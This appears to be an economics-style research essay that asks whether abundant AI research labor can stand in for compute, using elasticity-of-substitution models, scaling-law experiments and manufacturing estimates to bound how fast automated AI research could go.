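Data curation means selecting, cleaning and mixing the text a model trains on. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the DCLM dataset's creators claimed that it made training ten times as efficient, while most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. Laboratories may be able to gain from filtering web text only once. Cunningham and colleagues think AI labor could do more for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills, by producing new data and practice tasks.

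Data curation still requires experiments. An AI system can write a thousand filters, but somebody has to train models on the filtered text to see which filter helps.

Scaffolding improves a finished model without further training, by surrounding it with a program that lets it use tools, check its work or try again. Forethought lists scaffolding among the ways to improve AI without compute-heavy experiments, but does not measure how much compute it saves. Testing a scaffold still takes compute, because the model has to attempt many tasks. A scaffold that makes the model think longer also increases the compute needed for every later use. The same is true of reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but each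 answer takes substantially more compute.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

Many of these savings depend on small runs predicting large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. To match the Transformer's performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating from these runs, they estimate that the Transformer's advantage is about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels, even for an early Transformer.

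The new architecture's advantage grows because its loss falls faster with compute than the old one's. The part of the loss that a model can remove is roughly B/C^b, where C is training compute. If the old architecture has exponent b₁ and the new one has b₂, the new architecture's compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

Suppose the exponents are 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the new design's advantage by about 1.6. If the two designs tie at 10^16 operations, the new one would need about a sixteenth as much compute to match the old one at 10^22. If the new design instead needed twice as much compute as the old one at the small scale, a laboratory that ran only the small experiment would reject it, even though it would need only about an eighth as much at the large scale.

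A team can look for such cases by training at several sizes and comparing the trends, but trends are hard to estimate from small runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to estimate how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the older rule wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that a laboratory following it at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Later researchers attributed the error to the small models, an incomplete count of parameters, and a warm-up period that did not change with model size. More careful analysis might have found the last two problems without larger runs, in which case some of the wasted compute was due to a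 shortage of good labor.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient at frontier scale between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain might be only 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 operations. They conclude that laboratories would struggle to discover or benefit from such improvements without growing compute.

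*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on published models, found by contrast that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments, but they extrapolated from tiny models to budgets of 10^22 operations. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers might also shrink if researchers tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers.

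Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large scales, but suggest this may be because laboratories were scaling up. They report that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, a fixed and modest target, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Some of this reduction may come from data, faster code and inventions after 2023, none of which Gundlach and colleagues tested experimentally.

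*DataDecide* tests more directly whether rankings hold at larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 datasets using models with 150 million parameters, then compared the ranking with results at 1 billion. The two agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute than ranking at a single size. Predictability also varied by test. On an easy science test, experiments with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute gave useful rankings, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the large models themselves predicted the ranking better than chance.

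An error rate of one in five is less harmful than it sounds, because many of the errors probably involve datasets that perform almost equally well. A laboratory can also use small runs to make a shortlist. Training compute in *DataDecide* grows with the square of model size, so a 150-million-parameter run uses about 2.3 percent as much compute as a full-size run. Testing all 25 datasets at that size takes a little over half the compute of one full-size run, and training the best three at full size brings the total to about 3.6 full-size runs instead of 25. Five-sixths of that total goes to the three full-size runs, and more labor can reduce their number only if the laboratory trusts its small runs more.

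Small experiments also mislead when researchers test one change at a time. In ablation tests, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one by one and measured the gain from each. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. A laboratory with thousands of promising changes would therefore need extra runs to find which ones work together.

These findings are somewhat less worrying for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Its largest possible run would stay about the same size, so its small runs would not have to predict results at ever larger scales. Researchers could then improve their methods for predicting runs of that size, though these methods could still miss an idea that works only near that size.

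### Could enough minds replace the computer?

Forethought credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a thought experiment in which labor replaces compute completely. Training a neural network is only arithmetic, so an unlimited number of AI researchers could do it in their heads and obtain the result without running the experiment. Forethought calls this infeasible in practice, but uses it to argue that σ cannot stay below 1 in the absolute limit.

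The argument is mathematically valid. A CES function with σ below 1 limits output to a ceiling set by research compute, K, however much labor is added. But if c workers can do as much arithmetic as one unit of K, then L workers can supply L/c extra units. Those extra units grow without limit as L grows, however large c is, so output has no ceiling. A CES function with σ below 1 therefore can't be correct at every ratio of labor to compute. However, the argument does not show that σ rises within any range a laboratory could reach.

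One of the shorter proxy runs in the GPT-3 case took about 10^18 operations. A person doing one operation every ten seconds would need about 300 billion years to complete it. Human workers would at least add computation, because their brains don't use the laboratory's chips, but AI workers run on those chips. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it produces. If it needs ten tokens to multiply two numbers, it uses 2 trillion operations for a multiplication the chip could do in one. The laboratory would get 2 trillion times as much experimental arithmetic by using the same chips to run the experiment directly instead of running the AI researcher.

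Having an AI simulate an experiment by reasoning through every step takes at least as many operations as running the experiment directly. More efficient AI would reduce the extra compute needed, but with a fixed total stock of chips, simulating experiments this way could never increase the number of experiments.

AI researchers could still save compute by predicting a result without working through every step. μP, for example, came from working out mathematically how the best learning rate should change with width. But *Tensor Programs V* describes μP's success as a theoretical puzzle, because the best settings stabilize in fairly narrow networks while performance keeps improving with width. The paper leaves open why this happens and where else to expect it.

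## Why would the elasticity be higher in the long run than in the short run?

Techniques that save compute, such as μTransfer, take time to find and adopt, so extra labor should replace more compute over time than it does at first. This is an instance of the Le Chatelier principle in economics, in which Paul Samuelson showed that buyers respond at least as strongly to a small price change when they can adjust more things.

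Suppose a laboratory uses the cheapest method at today's prices, and then wages change. Being able to switch methods never raises its cost per result, because it can always keep the old method. On a graph of cost per result against the wage, the curve with switching touches the curve without switching at today's wage and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it bends at least as sharply there. Each curve's slope equals the labor used per result, so a sharper bend means that labor use responds more strongly to the wage. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, that means a higher σ.

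The principle implies that the long-run elasticity is at least as high as the short-run elasticity, but it does not determine the size of the gap. If no other method is worth using, the two are equal, and the argument does not imply that the long-run value reaches 1. The principle also compares two responses from the same starting point, so it does not imply that σ will rise as labor accumulates. A laboratory may arrive at a mix of inputs where it has fewer good alternatives.

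### A menu of rigid methods

The gap between the two elasticities can be large. Suppose each research method needs *a* units of compute and *b* units of labor per result, and neither input can replace the other, so σ is 0 for every method. Suppose also that laboratories can use any method for which *a* × *b* = 1. The old method has *a* = *b* = 1. The table shows how many results one unit of compute yields as labor grows.

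| Labor | Results with the old method | Best method | Results with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | a = 0.5, b = 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 1 | a = 0.2, b = 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | a = 0.1, b = 10 | 10 |

With 100 units of labor, the old method leaves 99 of them idle, while the method in the last row uses all of them and gives ten times as many results. With only one unit of labor, that method would give 0.1 results. No laboratory would choose it today, so nobody would have data on how well it works.

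The best method uses up both inputs. If Y is the number of results, then a = K/Y and b = L/Y, and putting these into ab = 1 gives KL/Y² = 1, or

Y = √(KL)

This is a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so the long-run σ is 1 even though each method has a σ of 0. Choosing the cheapest method gives the same result. If compute costs r and labor costs w, the cheapest method on the menu has a/b = w/r. When wages fall to a quarter of their previous level, compute per unit of labor also falls to a quarter, as σ = 1 requires.

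However, this result depends on the assumption that ab = 1. If the methods instead satisfy 0.5a^(−0.4) + 0.5b^(−0.4) = 1, the same steps lead to the CES function with ρ = −0.4. A hundredfold increase in labor then gives 3.9 results instead of 10, and output is again capped at 5.7 because every method uses at least 0.18 units of compute per result. Letting laboratories choose among rigid methods makes research more flexible, but how much more depends on which methods exist.

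### Where the menu comes from

Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives the menu of production methods from how people discover ideas. In his model, each idea is a production method with two randomly drawn efficiencies, one for using capital and one for using labor. A single method allows little or no substitution, but over time firms switch to whichever known method best suits their inputs.

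Jones assumes that the efficiencies follow Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a threshold falls by the same factor every time the threshold doubles. If a quarter of the methods that get at least 10 results from a unit of compute get at least 20, then a quarter of those that get at least 1,000 get at least 2,000. Very efficient methods are therefore rare, but there is no level of efficiency beyond which they suddenly become much rarer.

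The step from this assumption to σ = 1 is short. In terms of AI research, let s^(−p) be the chance that a method gets more than s results per unit of compute, and s^(−q) the chance that it gets more than s results per unit of labor, for s above 1. To produce more than y results, a method has to get more than y/K per unit of compute and more than y/L per unit of labor. If the two draws are independent, the chance of both is

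(y/K)^(−p) · (y/L)^(−q) = K^p L^q / y^(p+q)

The best of N methods typically produces the y at which this chance is about 1/N. Solving for y gives

Y ≈ (N K^p L^q)^(1/(p+q))

This is again Cobb–Douglas, with a weight of p/(p + q) on compute. If large savings of compute are rarer than large savings of labor, p is larger than q, and compute has more than half the weight.

The formula no longer holds once there is enough labor for every known method. After that, output depends only on compute and on the most compute-efficient known method. With 1,000 methods, p = q = 2 and one unit of compute, output rises from about 5.6 to 32 as labor grows from 1 to 32 units, and more labor adds nothing further. Extending that range of labor tenfold takes a hundred times as many methods. So even in this model, a laboratory that only picks from existing methods eventually can't raise output by adding labor,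 and σ stays at 1 only if researchers keep inventing new methods.

Other distributions lead to other elasticities. Suppose the chance of exceeding s falls like exp(−s^k) for both inputs, which makes extreme savings much rarer than under a Pareto distribution. The same steps then give a CES function with ρ = −k. If k is 1, σ is 0.5, and a laboratory that starts with equal amounts of both inputs can at most double its output by adding labor. If k is 0.2, σ is 0.83 and the limit is 32-fold. Both elasticities are higher than the σ of zero for a single method but below 1.

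Jones's result also depends on the two draws being independent. The economist Jakub Growiec (2006) kept the Pareto distributions but let the draws depend on each other, and obtained a broader class of functions that includes both Cobb–Douglas and CES. *A new class of production functions*, the journal version, reports that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn his result. In AI research, the draws would be dependent if, for example, the methods that save the most compute also tended to need an unusual amount of careful work.

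Jones's reason for choosing the Pareto distribution comes from the study of economic growth. He cites a finding by Samuel Kortum that models in which people search for ideas can produce steady growth only with Pareto distributions. An earlier draft, Jones (2003), *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, explains why he wants a model with steady growth. Income per person in the United States had grown for 125 years without a trend in the growth rate, while computers and other equipment became much cheaper. In a standard growth model, both facts can hold only if σ is 1 in the long run or if all technical progress makes labor more productive, and Jones thinks that falling equipment prices count against the second possibility. He admits in the draft that setting the long-run value at exactly 1 is "somewhat arbitrary", then offers the Pareto distribution as a justification.

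Steady growth is an odd requirement for a model used to judge whether AI progress will accelerate, though it is sensible for a model of the US economy over the past century.

### Choosing a point on a frontier

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, leave out the random draws and give firms a smooth frontier of methods. A firm can make its capital more productive by moving along the frontier, but only by making its labor less productive. In the short run, the firm keeps its method and has an elasticity of σ_SR. In the long run, it also chooses the best point on the frontier, and its elasticity becomes

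σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)² / (1 − σ_SR − η)

Here η measures how the trade-off between capital's productivity and labor's productivity changes along the frontier. If a 1 percent gain in capital's productivity always reduces labor's productivity by a constant percentage, η is zero. If each further gain reduces it by more than the last, η is negative, and if by less, η is positive. With a short-run σ of 0.2, the long-run σ is 0.6 when η is −0.8, 1 when η is 0, and 1.8 when η is 0.4.

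León-Ledesma and Satchi show that a firm settles on a method between the extremes only if η is below 1 − σ_SR. Under that condition the added term is never negative, so the long-run elasticity is never lower than the short-run one, in line with Samuelson. Whether it reaches 1 depends on whether saving compute gets harder as a laboratory saves more of it. If saving does get harder, a wider choice of methods raises σ but leaves it below 1.

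León-Ledesma and Satchi also show why estimates from data might miss the long-run value. They simulated an economy with a short-run σ of 0.2 and a long-run σ of 1, in which methods change gradually because changing them is costly. An ordinary regression on the simulated data estimated σ at 0.6, within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that time-series studies of US data report. The estimate was below 1 because the regression averaged over a period when methods were still adjusting. But an economy with η = −0.8 would have a true long-run σ of 0.6, so an estimate of 0.6 could come from an economy still moving slowly toward 1 or from one that has already reached a lower long-run value.

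As evidence for their model, they point to the share of US income that goes to workers. From 1948 to 2013, this share tended to fall when output rose over the business cycle, but the pattern faded or slightly reversed over longer periods. Their model reproduces this reasonably well. In their main comparison, each competing model uses one σ for all horizons, and none has a long-run σ of, say, 0.7. The fit is therefore better evidence that σ is higher in the long run than that its long-run value is 1.

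Automation is another way for firms to change methods. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as many complementary tasks that either a machine or a worker can do. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms hand more tasks to machines. By Samuelson's argument, this makes the elasticity between capital and labor higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, essentially all productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This suggests that fixed methods can be a severe constraint, although the paper is a preliminary draft that relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated.

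### Do long-run estimates for capital and labor reach 1?

Most direct estimates of σ stay below 1. León-Ledesma and Satchi's own model has a long-run σ of 1, but they cite Chirinko's 2008 survey as part of the evidence that σ is well below 1 over the time spans economists usually study.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that the results differed mainly because researchers made different assumptions about technological change. This fits an older observation, which Jones repeats in his 2003 draft, that estimates close to 1 often come from studies that are biased toward 1 because they ignore technological change. The working-paper version, *The elasticity of factor substitution between capital and labor*, covered 738 estimates from 41 studies. It gave a long-run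 σ of 0.6 to 0.7 and rejected Cobb–Douglas for all the elasticities it estimated.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), the largest survey, finds an even lower σ, averaging 0.5 after correction for publication bias. The uncorrected average of its 3,186 estimates from 121 studies is 0.9, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. An imprecise study can produce a very high or very low estimate by chance. If researchers mostly publish estimates that are positive and statistically significant, the imprecise estimates that get published will be too high on average. Published estimates with larger standard errors do tend to be higher.

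Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to studies with better methods, such as those that compare industries instead of countries or use information on the cost of capital. This lowers the figure to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose upper bound is 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective and that the 3,186 estimates do not all measure the same quantity.

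These differences would matter a lot if the figures applied to AI research. For each figure, the table shows the upper limit on the pace of research with compute fixed, calculated from the CES function with α = 0.5.

| Estimate for capital and labor | σ | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates | 0.9 | 512 |
| Average after correcting for publication bias | 0.5 | 2 |
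| Best methods | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Upper end of the interval for best methods | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Long-run estimate for the United States | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.8 to 5 |

A forecaster using the uncorrected average would expect compute to hardly limit research, but the corrected average implies that even unlimited labor would at most double the pace of research.

Newer estimates are no closer to 1. Jones and Tonetti report that Young (2025) found an elasticity between capital and labor of about 0.4 to 0.5.

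The case for a long-run value of 1 or more rests on less direct evidence. Capital's share of income has stayed roughly constant in the United States and Britain for long periods, as Cobb–Douglas predicts. But Jones also reports in a 2003 draft that the share rose from about 0.32 to 0.40 in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between the early 1980s and the 1990s, and that 22 of 35 US industries had significant trends in capital's share. He attributes such changes to a low short-run σ. Other economists, including Thomas Piketty, infer a long-run σ above 1 from the growth of capital's share in recent decades. León-Ledesma and Satchi consider that argument far from settled because of disputes over measurement, and Gechert and colleagues find it inconsistent with most estimates.

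The simulation in which a true σ of 1 produced an estimate of 0.6 is a good reason not to read too much into the surveys, but it does little to support a long-run σ of 1 in particular. Defenders of that value could use the simulation to dismiss almost any estimate below 1.

### How much of this carries over to AI research?

Davidson draws on this literature to argue that laboratories would reorganize research around abundant AI labor. In his article for Forethought, he claims that long-run estimates of σ are higher than short-run ones and that Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth well. He adds that if laboratories reorganized fast enough, the observed σ might be close to 1 almost from the start.

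Economic theory supports the claim that σ is higher in the long run. At any given mix of inputs, a laboratory that can change its methods has a σ at least as high as one that can't. Davidson gives no figures for the difference, and the surveys don't contain a clean estimate, but the theory doesn't depend on such figures.

The claim that σ reaches 1 has much weaker support. The evidence for it is mostly the steadiness of economic growth, and direct estimates point to lower values. Davidson might answer that figures for capital and labor are a poor guide to AI research, as he argues about manufacturing. But that would also weaken his own appeal to long-run growth, because the value of 1 comes from the same two inputs in the same economies. If the long-run σ for AI research were 0.7, reorganizing research would help, but progress could still reach only about five times today's pace.

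The historical evidence on Jones's mechanism also comes mostly from one direction. Over the past century, capital became cheap relative to labor, so firms looked for methods that got more out of each worker. Abundant AI labor would require methods that get more out of each unit of compute. In the model above, p and q are separate numbers, so long experience with large savings of labor tells us little about how rare large savings of compute are. Each result might even need some minimum amount of compute, which a century of rising capital per worker would not have revealed.

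Whether enough compute-saving methods exist depends on facts about machine learning that can't be derived from economic theory. μTransfer shows that a very large saving is possible for one kind of search. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the most valuable discoveries show clear benefits only at large scale, where experiments necessarily use a lot of compute. Neither finding describes the full range of methods. It is also uncertain how quickly laboratories could switch to methods that use less compute, and slow adjustment would keep σ near its short-run value during the period that matters for a forecast.

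Davidson also makes an argument that does not require σ to be 1 for research in general. He lists several routes to better AI, including small experiments, better experimental design and scaffolding, and argues that laboratories would use whichever route has the most favorable σ. In an invented example, today's main route has ρ = −0.4, and another has a σ of 1 but is only a tenth as productive at today's mix of inputs. A laboratory would ignore the second route now. Once it had about 2,600 times as much labor, the second route would overtake the first, and there would then be no ceiling.

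This works if each route can deliver progress without the others. If better AI requires progress on several of them together, such as new architectures as well as better data, the route that needs the most compute still limits overall progress. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how strong that effect can be in the wider economy. Even with automation spreading to more tasks and speeding up the discovery of ideas, output in their baseline is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration, because people still do some of the essential tasks and improve slowly at them.

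## Can rigid experiments add up to a flexible research program?

A laboratory with more labor can also change which projects it runs without changing its research methods. Suppose that at today's prices compute makes up 80 percent of the cost of testing an architecture and 20 percent of the cost of cleaning a dataset, and that neither project can trade one input for the other. If researchers become cheaper, the laboratory can run more data projects and fewer architecture projects, so it uses less compute per researcher. The laboratory then has a positive σ even though each project has a σ of zero.

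### Houthakker's result

The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have a σ of 1 even if every firm in it has a σ of 0, because the mix of firms can change. As Jones describes the model, each firm needs fixed amounts of capital and labor per unit of output and has limited capacity, so the economy can expand only by bringing in more firms. If the firms' efficiencies follow Pareto distributions, total output is a Cobb–Douglas function of total capital and total labor, which implies the σ of 1.

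A simple case shows why. Suppose each research project yields one result and needs *a* units of compute and *b* units of labor, and that projects are spread evenly over all values of *a* and *b* from zero upward. This is a Pareto case, because only half as many projects get by on half as much compute. If compute costs r, labor costs w and a result is worth 1, the laboratory runs every project for which ra + wb is at most 1. On a graph of *a* against *b*, those projects fill a right triangle with sides A = 1/r and B = 1/w. With one project per unit of area, the number of results is the area of the triangle. The average project needs A/3 units of compute and B/3 units of labor, so

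Y = AB/2, K = A²B/6, L = AB²/6

Dividing K by L gives A/B, which equals w/r. Compute per unit of labor therefore changes by 1 percent when the relative price does, so σ is 1. Multiplying K by L and solving for Y gives

Y = (4.5KL)^(1/3)

With compute fixed, a thousand times as much labor yields ten times as many results. The laboratory achieves this by dropping every project that needs more than a tenth of the old compute maximum and taking on projects that need up to a hundred times the old labor maximum.

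The exponents on K and L add up to two thirds, so doubling both inputs raises the number of results by only 59 percent, because the laboratory has already run the best projects and has to move on to worse ones. Jones rejects such capacity limits in his own model because a firm can use its best idea for everything it makes. The limits suit research projects better, since a laboratory gains little from discovering the same thing twice. But completed projects then drop out of the pool, and the laboratory has to keep finding new ones that need as little compute as the old ones.

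The Pareto assumption is strong because it implies that some worthwhile projects exist below any level of compute. If every project needed at least a fifth of today's average compute per result, changing the mix of projects could raise output at most fivefold. The evidence Jones collects for Pareto distributions doesn't settle whether the assumption holds here. He cites a study in which the most valuable German and American patents fit a Pareto distribution, although another distribution seemed to fit the whole range of patents better. Those data describe how much ideas are worth, but a laboratory would need to know how much compute it takes to test them.

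### What Oberfield and Raval measured

Economists have known since the 1960s that Houthakker's result depends on the distribution he assumed. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, therefore measured how much factories differ. In its simplest form, their formula is

aggregate σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × ε

When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, each plant uses somewhat more capital per worker, and the plant σ measures how much more. Costs also rise less at plants that rely heavily on capital, so these plants can charge relatively less and win customers from the others. The size of that shift depends on ε, the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its relative price rises by 1 percent.

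The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is the spending-weighted variance of that share across plants, divided by α(1 − α), where α is capital's share of costs for all plants together. If all plants have the same share, χ is 0 and no plant gains an advantage from a change in wages. If some plants use only capital and the rest use only labor, χ is 1 and all substitution happens between plants.

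Oberfield and Raval used census data on more than 180,000 US manufacturing plants per census year and compared plants in areas with different wages. They put the plant σ at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and the aggregate σ at 0.5 to 0.7. Plants within an industry turned out to be fairly similar, with an average χ of about 0.1. Demand elasticities ranged from 3 to 7 across industries in 1987, but plants also spend a lot on materials, which dampens the effect of wages on their prices. Allowing for materials reduces the average ε to 2.9. With a plant σ of 0.43, the average for that year, the formula gives

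0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 ≈ 0.68

which matches the average industry elasticity they report. Allowing for shifts between industries as well raises the figure for all of manufacturing to 0.72.

By 2007 the aggregate σ had fallen to 0.54. About half of the decline came from demand elasticities, which fell from an average of 5.0 to 3.3. The plant σ fell too. So a sector's σ can change because customers become less willing to switch, even if no factory changes how it works.

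Epoch's researchers took the figure of 0.7 that they applied to AI research from a 2014 version of the same study, and it is at the top of the published range. Oberfield and Raval also find that, once they allow for plants opening and closing, their main estimates are an upper bound and the true value is between 0.35 and 0.65 on average. With equal weights on the two inputs, using the 2007 value of 0.54 instead of 0.7 lowers the ceiling on the pace of research from five times today's to 2.3 times. If the comparison with manufacturing holds, the bottleneck is therefore probably tighter than Epoch expected.

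The formula also gives a reason to reject the comparison. The manufacturing figure combines how factories work, how much they differ and how readily their customers switch, and a laboratory could differ on all three. Whitfill and Wu, in *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025), call the existing evidence weak, by which they mainly mean the manufacturing estimate.

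### From factories to research directions

In an AI lab, research directions such as architecture, data and post-training take the place of plants, and the people who set the research budget take the place of customers. χ then measures how much compute's share of costs varies across directions, and ε measures how easily progress in one direction can replace progress in another.

Suppose every direction is completely rigid, so the plant σ is 0, and χ is 0.3. Two directions with equal budgets would have a χ of 0.3 if one spent 77 percent of its budget on compute and the other 23 percent. If ε is 3, the laboratory's σ is

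0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

If ε is 0.5, it is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The same rigid experiments can therefore add up to a laboratory that substitutes labor for compute almost as easily as under Cobb–Douglas, or to one that can barely do so at all, depending only on how the results combine.

Nobody seems to have published χ for an AI laboratory, though a laboratory could calculate it from its own accounts. It could well be higher than the 0.1 found in manufacturing, because AI research ranges from mathematical theory, which needs almost no compute, to large training runs. If projects are rigid, ε would have to be 10 for σ to reach 1 with a χ of 0.1, but only about 3.3 with a χ of 0.3.

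### Is one route enough, or are all of them needed?

Davidson argues that laboratories would use whichever route makes the best use of abundant labor, which implies a high elasticity of substitution (ε). In his Forethought article, he replaces the "weakest link" logic of the CES function with a "strongest link" model, in which only one route to much better AI has to work. A shortage of compute would then block progress only if it blocked every route.

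If each of five routes has an independent 70 percent chance of running into a compute bottleneck, the chance that all five do is 17 percent. If progress needs all five, the chance that none of them runs into a bottleneck is 0.2 percent. A forecaster's view of how many of the routes progress needs can therefore matter far more than their view of any single route.

However, the chances are probably not independent. Whitfill and Wu mention in their post that ideas may eventually need compute-intensive tests, whatever their origin. If improvements to data, architectures and post-training all have to pass the same compute-intensive test before a laboratory relies on them, a shortage of compute would slow all of them.

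On the opposing view, a laboratory has to improve every part of the process that produces a model, so ε is low. Cunningham and colleagues raise a version of this concern when they suggest that AI systems might become very good at some types of algorithmic improvement but not at others, and that the rest would then hold back the feedback loop. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect algorithms to be strong complements to data and compute. Better algorithms would then be a poor replacement for more data, even if a laboratory could develop them with labor alone.

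A reader of Davidson's Forethought article suggested that progress might be uneven because AI systems would have much more experience to learn from in some skills than in others. They can easily practice writing fast code, since they can measure the result immediately, but they would have much less experience in skills such as judging which new ideas are worth pursuing. Another participant agreed that the systems would be weakest where they had least experience, but expected them to gather experience in every part of AI research in parallel. Uneven progress matters much more if a laboratory needs every part of the research.

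There is a fairly good argument that ε is high for improvements that reduce training compute. If one improvement halves the compute needed to train a model and an unrelated one halves it again, the laboratory needs a quarter as much, whether the second halving comes from data or architecture. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests on small models, several improvements together gave less than the product of their separate gains, so some of them did part of the same job. If each had been useless without the rest, the combined gain would have been larger than that product. But reducing training compute is only one kind of progress. Making a model work reliably on long projects may require better training tasks, better memory and better ways of checking results, and large gains in one of these might not make up for failure in another.

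A single route can also run out. Faster code can replace other kinds of progress only until programs approach the peak speed of the chips. One route is enough only if it keeps delivering improvements for as long as the acceleration lasts.

Both sides may be right about different levels of the research program. In manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found that customers switch readily between plants in the same industry but much less between industries, where they set the elasticity at 1. In AI research, two ways of choosing a learning rate are probably close substitutes, while better data may be a poor substitute for a better architecture.

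The same formula can combine the two levels. Suppose projects within each part of the training process are rigid but differ a lot in how much compute they need, with χ = 0.3 and ε = 3. Each part then has a σ of 0.9. If the parts themselves differ little in compute needs, with χ = 0.1, and are poor substitutes for each other, with ε = 0.5, the laboratory's σ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The laboratory can substitute labor for compute almost as easily as each part can, because each part has its own low-compute projects. If instead the differences lie mostly between the parts, with χ = 0.05 within them and 0.25 between them, and the values of ε are unchanged, each part has a σ of 0.15 and the laboratory's σ is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.24. So even if every part has to improve, compute may not be a tight bottleneck at first. It becomes one if some essential part, perhaps the testing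 of new architectures, has no projects that use little compute.

### Why reallocation runs out

The formula describes the response to a small change in prices. Oberfield and Raval state that their aggregate σ applies only to a first approximation, at a given allocation of capital and labor. A large increase in labor changes χ.

The two rigid directions from the earlier example, with compute shares of 77 and 23 percent, show how rigid experiments can add up to a flexible program. The table gives the best mix of the two directions as labor grows, with compute fixed and ε = 3.

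| Labor | Share of compute used by the compute-heavy direction | Pace of research | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.62 | 0.07 |
| 3.2 or more | 8% | 1.63 | 0 |

As labor grows, the laboratory moves compute from the heavy direction to the light one, where each unit of compute employs more labor. By the time labor has tripled, little compute is left in the heavy direction, and labor is so cheap that compute accounts for most of the cost in both directions. The two directions then have nearly the same cost shares, so χ is close to 0 and σ falls to its value for a single project. Beyond about 3.2 times today's labor, extra researchers have nothing useful to do.

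If labor tripled, a constant σ of 0.9 would give almost the same result, with research at 1.70 times today's pace. With a thousand times today's labor, it would give 16.6 times today's pace, about ten times what the two directions can deliver. A forecaster who correctly measured σ at 0.9 today could therefore greatly overestimate the speedup from automation, even if research methods never changed.

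Even if the two directions were perfect substitutes and the laboratory could drop the heavy one, the pace would reach only 2.2 times today's. The two directions now use, on average, 2.2 times as much compute per unit of progress as the light one alone, and once the light one has all the compute, the laboratory has no lighter project to move to. With an ε of 0.5, the limit would be 1.09 times today's pace.

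These limits are low because the example has only two directions. A laboratory with many directions could reallocate further, and in Houthakker's model it could do so indefinitely, because some project always needs even less compute. For actual laboratories, the limit depends on the least compute a project needs to make useful progress. Most of the proposed low-compute routes, including scaffolding and data curation, still require test runs. If that remains true, changing the mix of projects can raise σ for a while, but the gains will end unless researchers also find ways to run those tests with less compute.

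## Is making compute go further the same as replacing it with labor?

If researchers find a way to run each test with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. This relieves a shortage of compute without replacing any of it with labor. Economists would call it compute-augmenting progress and would multiply K by a factor B, which starts at 1 and rises as methods improve:

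Y = [α(BK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A rise in B changes neither α nor σ. When a laboratory substitutes labor for compute, it moves along an unchanged function by using more labor per unit of compute.

The difference shows when the extra labor stops. A team that saves compute by checking its code more thoroughly would lose that saving if it stopped the extra checking, while the saving from μTransfer, the method of tuning a large model through a small one, would remain. In the formula, the extra checking is a rise in L, and the invention of μTransfer is a rise in B.

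When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With α = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/B + 1/L). The table shows the pace of research for several combinations of labor and B.

| Labor | B | Pace of research | Ceiling at that B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 20 |

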